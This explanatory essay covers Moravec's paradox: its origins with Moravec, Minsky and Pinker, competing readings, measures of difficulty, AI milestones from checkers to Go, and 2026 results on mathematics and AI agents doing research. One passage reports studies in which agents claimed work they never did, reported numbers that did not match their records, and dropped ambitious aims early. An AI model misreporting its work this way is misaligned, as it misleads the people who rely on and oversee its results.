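# Moravec's Paradox: Why Skills That Are Easy for People Are Hard for Machines, and Whether Difficulty Is a Single Scale

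## What Moravec and Minsky claimed, and three ways to read it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers can do well at tasks people find hard, such as board games and formal reasoning, but badly at tasks small children do easily, such as seeing what is in a room and crossing it. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who made the comparison in *Mind Children* (1988, pages 15–16). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers up to adult level at checkers and intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers and economists still use the idea to guess which human work machines will take over first.

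Moravec's comparison is slightly uneven because he compared a collection of single-purpose programs with one child who has many skills. A checkers program is a narrow system, built for one task and unable to do anything else. A one-year-old has many sensorimotor skills, which combine sensing and movement, such as crawling around a chair or picking up a spoon.

### The claim in the books

Moravec had been working toward the comparison for some years. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) presented it as a puzzle about speed. Computers of the day did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, and expert systems, programs that reason about one narrow field, ran at roughly human speed. Yet a computer of the same kind needed five hours to drive the Stanford Cart, a robot steered by television camera, across a large room. The Cart moved a meter at a time, and the computer worked for about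 fifteen minutes before each move.

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Two chess machines at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the hundred best players in the world, but they needed someone to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

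Moravec thought the gap was temporary. In the 1984 essay, he blamed it on computers that were too weak and put human equivalence about twenty years off. In the 1991 essay, he estimated that the hardware would take a little under fifty years. He also held that reasoning was easier "in an absolute sense" than perceiving and acting, and that people misjudge this because evolution has had far longer to perfect their eyes and limbs than their logic. He makes the same point in *Mind Children*, writing that abstract thinking is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

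Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had reached a related conclusion while building a machine to stack children's blocks. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert worked with their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to connect a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer. Getting the machine to stack blocks took several years and hundreds of small programs. They had to program even rules that adults find too obvious to state, such as not taking a block out of the tower to build the tower higher. Minsky concluded in *The Society of Mind* (1986, page 29) that "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." He meant that people notice simple mental processes that fail more than complicated ones that run smoothly.

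This is a claim about introspection. It gives a reason to distrust anyone's offhand opinion of what is simple, and it applies to planning and common sense as much as to sight and movement. It does not imply that whatever feels hard is actually simple. Someone could accept everything on Minsky's page and still expect theorem-proving to be very difficult for machines.

The slogan came later, when Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Pinker's example was a four-year-old rather than Moravec's one-year-old, so his list of easy abilities includes answering a question as well as recognizing a face, lifting a pencil and walking across a room. He suggested stumping a computer by asking whether zebras wear underwear. Any current chatbot can answer that, so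 this part of the list is out of date, whether or not lifting a pencil is still hard for machines. Pinker also predicted from the slogan that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

The idea predates all of these writers. The AI pioneer Allen Newell (1983), in a history of the field's disputes, described it as a "myth" that grew up between 1955 and 1965, when two groups of researchers were drifting apart. One group worked on recognizing patterns such as letters and speech. The other worked on games, proofs and puzzles, and thought recognition rather trivial. According to Newell, the belief spread in reaction to this that the higher reasoning functions were easy to automate and that the real problem was the functions people share with animals. Moravec's own passage,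 as quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), has a trace of the same quarrel. It begins with his impression that in the early 1970s some people who had written successful reasoning programs blamed the poor results in robotics on the sort of people who went into it. Newell's history explains why the belief appealed to one side, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of either kind of task, so it does not settle whether the belief was true.

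### How the claim changed in retelling

The smallest change is in the wording of the quotation. The common version has computers performing at adult level "on intelligence tests". *On logic and generative AI* quotes a longer extract, which has "solving problems on intelligence tests". Solving one kind of test problem is a much smaller achievement than passing the test.

Two papers from 2026 change the claim more. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) credits Moravec with the view that socializing and recognizing emotions are hard for computers, as well as grasping objects, and adds mathematics to the easy tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) turns the original claim about two groups of tasks into a general rule about the tasks people find easiest and those they find difficult, with locomotion and chess as examples.

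*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), an economics paper, treats the gap as a fixed property of physical work. It writes the amount of a task that gets done as X = L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the computing power used on the task, and α is the computation that replaces one unit of human work. The model assumes that α settles at a finite value for cognitive tasks and at a much larger value for physical ones. For some physical tasks it assumes that α goes to infinity, so no amount of computing ever replaces the worker. Moravec, by contrast, was describing the computers of the 1980s when he wrote "difficult or impossible", and he expected better ones to close the gap.

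Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, uses the paradox differently, to correct the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. One of Mitchell's examples is the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. In another, researchers at Google DeepMind describe the board game Go as one of the most challenging of domains. "Challenging for whom?" Mitchell asks, and offers charades as a game well beyond the machines of the time. Rejecting the assumption leaves open whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines, or whether the two kinds of difficulty have little to do with each other.

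### Three readings, and what would refute each

Moravec's paradox can be read as three different claims. The *original claim*, which Moravec made in 1988, is that machine perception and movement lagged far behind machine performance on games and intelligence tests. The *inverse claim*, the popular version, is that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. The *no-correlation claim* is weaker: how hard a task is for people does little to predict whether it is hard or easy for machines.

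The original claim is about the machines of 1988. A 1988 robot with the sight and agility of a one-year-old would have refuted it, and so would evidence that the checkers and test-solving programs of the time fell well short of ordinary adults. A robot that matched the child today would not refute the claim, but it might weaken Moravec's explanation. If engineers built it with far less computing power than he thought necessary, perception was not as hard "in an absolute sense" as he supposed.

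A single counterexample is enough to refute the inverse claim if it is taken literally, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives several in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Tic-tac-toe and judging how bright an image is are easy for both people and machines, while predicting stock prices and reading an undeciphered script are hard for both. A fairer version of the claim is that tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. To test that, Narayanan proposes rating how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. An upward slope, or no slope, would refute the claim.

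The sample is hard to get. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but their designers choose the tasks for their own purposes. Critics such as Narayanan suspect that the paradox's stock examples were selected in a similar way.

A reliable correlation, whether positive or negative, would refute the no-correlation claim. Confirming the claim is hard because crude ratings of difficulty pull the measured correlation toward zero, so a result near zero may only reflect poor measurement.

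### What "difficulty" can mean

All of this assumes that a task has an established difficulty. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* criticizes psychologists for often treating a task's difficulty for people as the complexity of the task itself. Its example is multiplying two six-digit numbers, which people find much harder than recognizing a friend in a photograph. For people, difficulty can mean the error rate, the time an attempt takes, or the training needed beforehand. For machines, it can mean the error rate, the computation required, the data needed for learning, or the date when a machine first succeeded.

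Multiplying two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper by the school method takes a hundred single-digit products and then a long addition, perhaps two hundred steps in all. Someone who slips once in every two hundred steps will get the whole answer right only about 37% of the time. The task is therefore hard when measured by error rate or time, but fairly easy when measured by training, since many children know the method by the age of ten or eleven. A violinist can play a three-minute piece almost without a slip after a decade of lessons, so which of the two tasks is harder for people depends on the measure.

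Measures of difficulty for machines also give different results depending on the machine, so calling a task "hard for machines" is incomplete without saying which kind. An ordinary processor multiplies the numbers in a few billionths of a second, makes no errors and needs no data, and mechanical calculators could do the job in the nineteenth century. A neural network that has to learn multiplication from worked examples needs a great many of them, and it tends to make more mistakes as the numbers grow longer unless it writes out the steps or uses a calculator.

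Each measure also has a weakness. The date of first success depends on how many people tried and how much money they had, as well as on the task. Training is easy to undercount, because infants learn to see without lessons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks quoted in *On logic and generative AI*, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) instead uses the spread of human performance, on the view that people differ widely at tasks they consider hard and very little at tasks they find easy. But the spread also shrinks to nothing on a task that nobody can do, so a low figure could mean that the task is either very easy or very hard.

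Ratios need the most care, and much of the case for the paradox consists of them. Moravec's factors of a million compare machines with people, and so does the α of the economic model. Suppose a machine needs the same computation for two tasks, while a person needs ten seconds for one and ten minutes for the other. The machine's advantage is sixty times larger on the task that takes the person longer, although both are equally hard for the machine. A list of such ratios will seem to support the inverse claim even if machine difficulty never varies. Moravec partly recognized this. *Robots That Rove* estimates that one hundred-millionth of the neurons in a brain, rewired as an adding circuit, could sum a thousand numbers a second. People are bad at sums because of how their brains are organized, so a ratio of machine speed to human speed reflects that organization as well as any difficulty in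 the sums themselves.

### One scale, two scales or none

People discussing the paradox often treat three questions as one. Do tasks line up from easy to hard on one scale for people? Do they for machines? If both scales exist, are they the same?

For people, a single scale would mean that anyone who can do a harder task can usually do the easier ones, and that different people would rank the tasks in roughly the same order. A chess master who cannot swim and a swimmer who cannot play chess would rank those two tasks in opposite orders, which counts against a single scale, at least for skills that depend on practice. This test hardly applied to individual machines in 1988, since a checkers program would fail every other task on the list. Anyone who ranks tasks "for machines" in that period is treating a collection of machines, the best available for each task, as one competitor.

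The inverse claim and the no-correlation claim both require that the two scales exist, and the inverse claim also requires that one be the reverse of the other. The original claim requires neither scale because it compares only two groups of tasks, although Moravec's talk of absolute difficulty does assume a common measure, computation.

A toy case shows how much the third question matters. It has four tasks: recognizing a friend in a clear photograph, recognizing the friend in a blurred one, multiplying two-digit numbers and multiplying ten-digit numbers. A plausible order for people, from easy to hard, is clear photograph, short multiplication, blurred photograph, long multiplication. For the computers of 1988, it would be short multiplication, long multiplication, clear photograph, blurred photograph. The rank correlation between the two orders is zero. Within each field, though, the order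 is the same for people and machines, because blur makes faces harder to recognize and extra digits make multiplication harder for both. The correlation would be perfectly negative if we kept only the clear photograph and the long multiplication, and perfectly positive if we kept only the two photographs.

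## The historical record: which tasks machines mastered, and when

The evidence behind Moravec's comparison came from about thirty years of laboratory work on games, theorem-proving, planning and robot vision. Every program was narrow, and people did part of each task before the program started. They wrote out the rules, typed in the position or painted the blocks a single color. They did much more of this for the games than for the robots, which explains some of the gap Moravec saw.

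### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran at IBM in the 1950s, chose its moves by looking ahead several turns. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backward, assuming that each player would pick the best move available. Samuel supplied the rules and the features to score, such as the number of pieces on each side, and the program learned from experience how much weight to give each feature. It beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two of the world's strongest players. "Adult level" was a fair description, because the program could beat most people who knew the rules but could not beat a master.

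Chinook, a checkers program by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, began to beat human champions consistently in 1994. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Chess took longer. The first full chess program, written by Alex Bernstein, ran at IBM in 1958 and played terribly. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plots the ratings of chess machines from about 800 (a hopeless beginner) in 1956 to over 2700 (a world champion) in 1997. He attributes the rise to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

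The increase in speed matters because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with each extra move. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves, seven by each side. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so fourteen half-moves make 35^14 sequences, or about 4 × 10^21. Checking them all at Deep Blue's speed would take over 600,000 years. Chess programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. At its best, this cuts the number of sequences to about 35^7, or 64 billion, which Deep Blue could check in a little over five minutes. Tournament rules allowed it about three minutes a move, so this rough calculation gives a depth close to the fourteen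 half-moves it averaged.

Deep Blue's builders gave it the rules of chess, a large library of openings and endings, and scoring functions they had tuned with help from grandmasters. It ran on 256 chips that could only process chess moves. Deep Blue could not have played checkers without a new program, and an IBM employee moved its pieces on the board.

### STRIPS and Shakey

The best-known planning program of the period was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed at the Stanford Research Institute to plan errands for a wheeled robot called Shakey. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) represents the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements, and describes each action by a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add.

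Suppose the robot is at *a*, a box is at *b*, and the goal is to have the box at *c*. The planner compares the goal with the list and finds that the box is in the wrong place. It then searches for an action that would fix this and selects "push the box from *b* to *c*", whose precondition is that the robot is at *b*. That statement is not on the list either, so it becomes a smaller goal, which "go from *a* to *b*" achieves. The finished plan is to go to *b* and then push the box to *c*. The planner assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions. An earlier planner made no such assumption, so each time the robot moved, the planner might have to prove that a box elsewhere in the room had stayed put.

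Nilsson and Fikes point out that a simple table can describe the state of play in a puzzle or game, while a robot needs many facts about objects, openings and walls. People or other programs had to supply those facts. They also separated an action's description, which the planner used, from the routine that drove the motors. A plan containing "push the box" therefore depended on a routine that could find the box and push it straight. Looking back, Fikes and Nilsson described this as a simple formulation in which the robot takes one action at a time and nothing else changes. If a visitor moved the box, the stored facts became false and the plan based on them became invalid.

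Shakey was slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that on "a very good day" it could make and carry out a plan for pushing blocks over a period of hours. He had described the general pattern in his 1991 essay, writing that in the early 1970s pure reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. This comparison is better evidence for the original claim than any chess match, because the same laboratories ran both kinds of program on similar computers.

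### The summer vision project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Seymour Papert (1966) proposed using summer workers at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose the task partly because it could be split into pieces that people could work on separately. The plan has since become a standard joke about the early confidence of computer vision research, usually told as a professor asking some students to solve vision by September, which overstates what the memo proposed.

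The program was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. In July it would work with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face having a uniform color or texture, against a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them and cylindrical batteries, and after that to tools and cups. Papert had removed most of what makes ordinary scenes difficult, but the plan was still far too optimistic.

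Progress over the next three years was slow. Minsky and Papert (1969), in their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, called most past attempts at analyzing scenes "rather fruitless". They blamed the usual design, in which a program cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped the edges into objects and then named them, with mistakes at each stage carrying over to the next. Even three white cubes against a dark background were hard to analyze, because the scene contained reflections of one cube in another, a bright line along a front edge, a crack, two kinds of shadow boundary and a spot of dirt. A program often could not determine whether a faint line was an edge without first identifying the object.

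Parts of the system did work. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE decided which regions of a clean line drawing belonged to the same solid body, and a program by Patrick Winston identified wedges, rows and towers. Minsky and Papert remark that their group had solved problems about clean drawings before it could get such drawings from a camera. So even within vision, researchers first solved the problems that started from a tidy description.

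### Choosing the move and picking up the piece

A chess robot has to do both kinds of work. To choose a move, a program needs to know what is on each of the 64 squares. Each square has only thirteen possible states: empty, or occupied by one of six types of piece in either color. The whole position fits into 32 bytes, and in the 1980s a person typed it in. The program then had to choose one of about 35 legal moves.

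To pick up a knight, a chess-playing robot starts with a camera image made of hundreds of thousands of brightness values. It has to work out which values belong to the knight under the room's lighting, where the knight stands within its square, and how to lower the gripper without knocking over the bishop beside it. Even then, the knight may slip. The robot can choose its move from a list of 35 legal options, but it has no comparable list for grasping the piece.

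But the example has a weakness, because engineers could make the second task easy by changing the board. Novag's Robot Adversary, a chess computer that went on sale in 1982, moved its own pieces with a mechanical arm. It used a matching set of pieces on a board with built-in sensors, so the arm always reached for a known shape at a known place. Moravec was careful to specify a machine for "finding and moving normal chess pieces", and finding them was most of the difficulty. Relying on fixed positions also creates a risk of injury. At a Moscow tournament in 2022, a chess robot's gripper closed on and broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent who had reached for a piece too early.

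The two halves of the example also use different standards. Deep Blue matched the best player in the world at choosing moves, while the robot only has to match an ordinary child at lifting the pieces. This difference doesn't undermine the original claim, which was about adults and infants, but it makes the contrast look simpler than it is.

### Image recognition and Go

In 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet won an annual contest in labeling photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million pictures, each of which people had sorted into one of a thousand categories. During training, the network's output was compared with the correct label, and some 60 million internal numbers were adjusted slightly to make that label more likely next time. In the contest, the correct label was missing from the network's top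 five choices for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network only labeled pictures, and could not estimate how far away an object was or direct a robot to reach for it.

Both sides of the argument about the paradox cite this result as support. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan treats it as evidence that the paradox has no predictive power. He points out that, until the breakthrough, people gave computer vision as a prime example of a task that was easy for humans and hard for machines. He adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

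Moravec, however, had said that progress in vision depended on faster computers. By 1998 he could give rough figures for the computing power that some visual tasks required, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a patch of gray took 10, and following a road took 100. Programs for reading print and transcribing speech had also improved as computers got faster. Moravec expected programs to learn more and more of their content from examples, and factories to do the training on large computers and copy the results into cheap robots.

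The arithmetic supports him. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which the team ran on two graphics cards in under a week. A 1-MIPS computer, the kind most AI researchers had in the 1980s, would have needed about 15,000 years if each operation counted as one instruction. It would have needed over twenty minutes to label a single photograph with the finished network. Narayanan agrees that computing power was the cause, saying the breakthrough took as long as it did because it required graphics chips.

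Faster computers only partly explain the improvement. The other teams in 2012 could have bought the same graphics cards and had the same pictures to learn from, but their error rates were more than ten percentage points higher. Moravec was right that a lack of computing power was holding vision back, but in 1991 he had listed neural nets, the method that later succeeded, among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

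Narayanan's example is therefore evidence against using the paradox to predict that machines will keep failing at tasks children find easy. Anyone who made that prediction about image recognition in 2010 was soon proved wrong. The example doesn't count against the original claim, which didn't include such a forecast. Machines learned to recognize photographs well after they mastered checkers and chess, as Moravec would have expected, but he couldn't have used the paradox to predict that this would happen in 2012.

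Similar methods worked for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, too many to search as Deep Blue did, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring a position. For AlphaGo, Google DeepMind trained one neural network to propose moves, using some 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It trained another to estimate who was winning, using games the program had played against itself. The program then searched only the promising lines of play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It could play only Go, and a member of the DeepMind team placed its stones on the board.

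AlphaGo doesn't fit neatly on either side of Moravec's comparison. Go is a game of adult reasoning, but the part programmers had been unable to automate was judging a position at a glance, which strong players can do but find hard to explain. AlphaGo made this judgment with a neural network closely related to those that label photographs.

### What the dates depend on

The milestones so far are checkers in the 1950s, chess in 1997, recognizing objects in photographs in 2012 and Go in 2016. Each date depended on the computers and data available at the time as well as on the difficulty of the task, so the tasks may not be listed here in order of difficulty.

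Moravec's own history shows that the dates can mislead, because some fields had much faster computers than others. By his account, the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper, but research money shrank and more researchers shared it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The typical machine cost $10 million in the mid-1960s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Chess was the main visible exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so a 1-MIPS machine could have examined about sixty positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. This difference in equipment must account for some of the fifteen years between Deep Blue and AlexNet.

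Data had a similar effect. AlexNet's training pictures came from the web, and in 1980 nobody could have collected a million labeled photographs at reasonable cost.

Lack of effort is a weaker explanation for the delay in vision, because able people worked on the problem for decades. The 1972 *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* explains that Minsky and Papert's group chose to work on blocks and children's stories because it thought them better suited than puzzles and games to the study of common sense. In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky was still struck that computers had solved advanced students' mathematics problems in 1961, while no robot had the general physical competence of a two- or three-year-old.

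A machine's first success at a task sets an upper limit on the task's difficulty, because it shows that the task was possible by then with those resources. It doesn't show that the task was impossible earlier. Long failure by well-equipped researchers is also evidence of difficulty, but only for the methods and machines they had. A list of famous dates has all of these problems, while comparisons within one laboratory, such as between Shakey's planning and its handling of blocks, avoid some of them.

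### Closed domains, open domains and checkable answers

Narayanan proposes sorting the record instead by whether a task's domain is closed or open. He argues that symbolic reasoning like that of STRIPS works well only in closed domains, which are narrow and have fully specified rules. Chess is the standard example. In open domains, such as law or scientific research, nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and reasoning requires common sense. He thinks AI researchers wrongly concluded from success at chess that reasoning in general was easy for machines.

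If he is right, the reasoning tasks in Moravec's comparison were mostly closed and the perception tasks mostly open, so the comparison mixed two differences. We can separate the effect of openness from that of task type using examples from the 1980s, several of them Moravec's own.

| | Closed domain | Open domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Chess and checkers: strong | Medical diagnosis: a program given a broken bicycle might prescribe an antibiotic |
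| Sensing and moving | Spot-welding cars, or moving pieces on a sensor board: good enough to sell | Finding blocks on a table, or crossing a room: slow and unreliable |

Machines did well on the tasks in the left column and badly on those in the right, in every row. Moravec noticed part of this pattern, since he grouped common-sense knowledge with perception, but his contrast between thinking and perceiving still makes the pattern hard to see.

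Image recognition doesn't fit this account well, because machines learned to label photographs even though these come from the open world and no set of rules covers them. Narayanan's second suggestion fits better. He says a lack of verifiers, or automatic ways to tell good answers from bad ones, may be what limits reasoning. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won each, but it can't get quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. AlexNet had such a check because people had already attached the right answer to every training picture. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned from the rules and the results of its own games, without any human games. It won all hundred games it played against the version that had defeated Lee.

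### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

Mathematics is a hard test of the two suggestions. It has exact rules and a way of checking proofs, but it is hardly narrow, and no list of legal moves covers the ideas a proof might need. For decades, machines found proofs by brute search. The Logic Theorist of 1956 worked at the level of a novice, according to Moravec's *ripples and puddles* (2000). In 1996 another such program, EQP, ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture about Boolean algebra that had been open for sixty years.

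Progress in 2026 was much greater. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Huang Xiaoyi (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. Some of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

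These results count against part of what Narayanan wrote in January 2026. He said that much of his work rested on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, though he allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time. One came in mathematics within the year, from general models rather than narrow systems. His point about verifiers held up much better than his point about narrow domains.

He and two colleagues now emphasize whether a task's results can be checked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write of "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their evidence comes largely from a study on which all three worked. For that study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one question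 per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

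Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. But other studies had similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write fifteen follow-ups each to scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

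AI agents can do well on research problems when their solutions can be scored. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents a hundred research problems from 23 fields, each with a working solution to improve and a fixed measure of improvement. The two best agents beat established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of the problems, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. Agents can also complete messy tasks when success is easy to recognize. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of some login details.

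However, a score is not always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments to measure their progress and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from the human method. The result may differ from Xuan's because recombining known methods was not enough for this task. If so, the need for a new idea is a separate source of difficulty.

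None of this fits the inverse claim well. Solving FrontierMath's hardest problems and choosing a good research question are both very hard for people, and in 2026 machines were much better at the first than at the second. It is less certain that this gap is growing than that it exists, because scores on checkable tasks can be plotted over time, while most studies of open-ended tasks are single measurements from the past few months. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models.

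## The evolutionary explanation and its tests

Moravec attributed the gap between reasoning and perception to their evolutionary history, not to closed domains or checkable answers. Other writers have since revised the idea and used it to forecast which jobs AI will take over first.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec based his argument on how long each skill has been evolving. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection improves a skill by preserving small inherited changes that help animals survive and breed. If it has worked on one skill ten thousand times longer than on another, the older skill should be much closer to the best possible. People are therefore superb at seeing and moving but mediocre at logic,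 and an engineer has much farther to go to match them on the older skills.

Moravec's figure of a billion years is high, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and modern humans to a few hundred thousand years ago. By those dates, seeing and moving are more than a thousand times older than modern humans.

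In his 1998 paper on computer hardware, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer performance. Arithmetic and memorization are the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. The height of the land represents how good people are at a task, not how hard the task is. If evolution had made people as good at chess as Deep Blue, machines would have matched them much later, even though the game would be the same.

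*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever. It argues that Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with a modern program, which is fairly easy to write. So the evolutionary argument can explain why machines matched people at chess before they did at walking. It doesn't establish Moravec's further claim that perception is harder "in an absolute sense". He needed a unit of difficulty that didn't depend on people to support that claim, and he used computer instructions.

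### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power begins with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibers leave each retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

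Moravec then scaled up by volume. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a whole brain would be equivalent to a computer running at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He estimated that a person doing general calculation manages less than one instruction a second. These estimates express the paradox in a single unit by comparing the brain's processing rate when it runs a body with its rate when it does sums.

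Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody has measured how much of the brain a chess move uses, so a ratio of one in three thousand would have seemed just as plausible.

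Moravec's scaling from retina to brain is a bigger problem. He gave the retina an area of less than one square centimeter, but an adult retina covers about eleven. At the thickness he used, half a millimeter, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume, which lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power to roughly 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue would then have matched a whole brain, implying that Kasparov needed his brain's full computing power to play chess.

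Others questioned the estimate when it appeared. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why anyone should think computing power was the limit. He argued that many researchers had avoided the fields where progress followed hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields looked limited by hardware. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge, but he still thought computing power was what was limiting progress for the time being.

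Anders Sandberg, another commentator in the same exchange, preferred to count neurons. The brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also tried a method based on signals between groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can build two small neurons or one large one from the same resources. He admitted that the retina is not typical. The estimates in this discussion differ by a factor of ten thousand, so they are too rough to rank one human skill against another, but all of them put the brain's computing power far above that of 1988 computers.

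### Erdil's revision

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain has about as much computing power as one H100, an AI chip. The H100 is far too expensive for a home computer, but that much power did arrive on a single chip roughly when Moravec predicted. Machines still lagged behind people at many things, so Erdil looked for something other than computing power to explain the paradox.

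His figures are easy to reproduce. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between one and a hundred times a second. If each signal counts as about one arithmetic operation, the brain does between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. At the lower rate, it could do all the computation used to train AlexNet in under an hour and a half. By about age thirty, a person has lived for a billion seconds, and their brain has done between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. According to Erdil, the leading AI systems already use more computation than that and far more data. The brain must therefore have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

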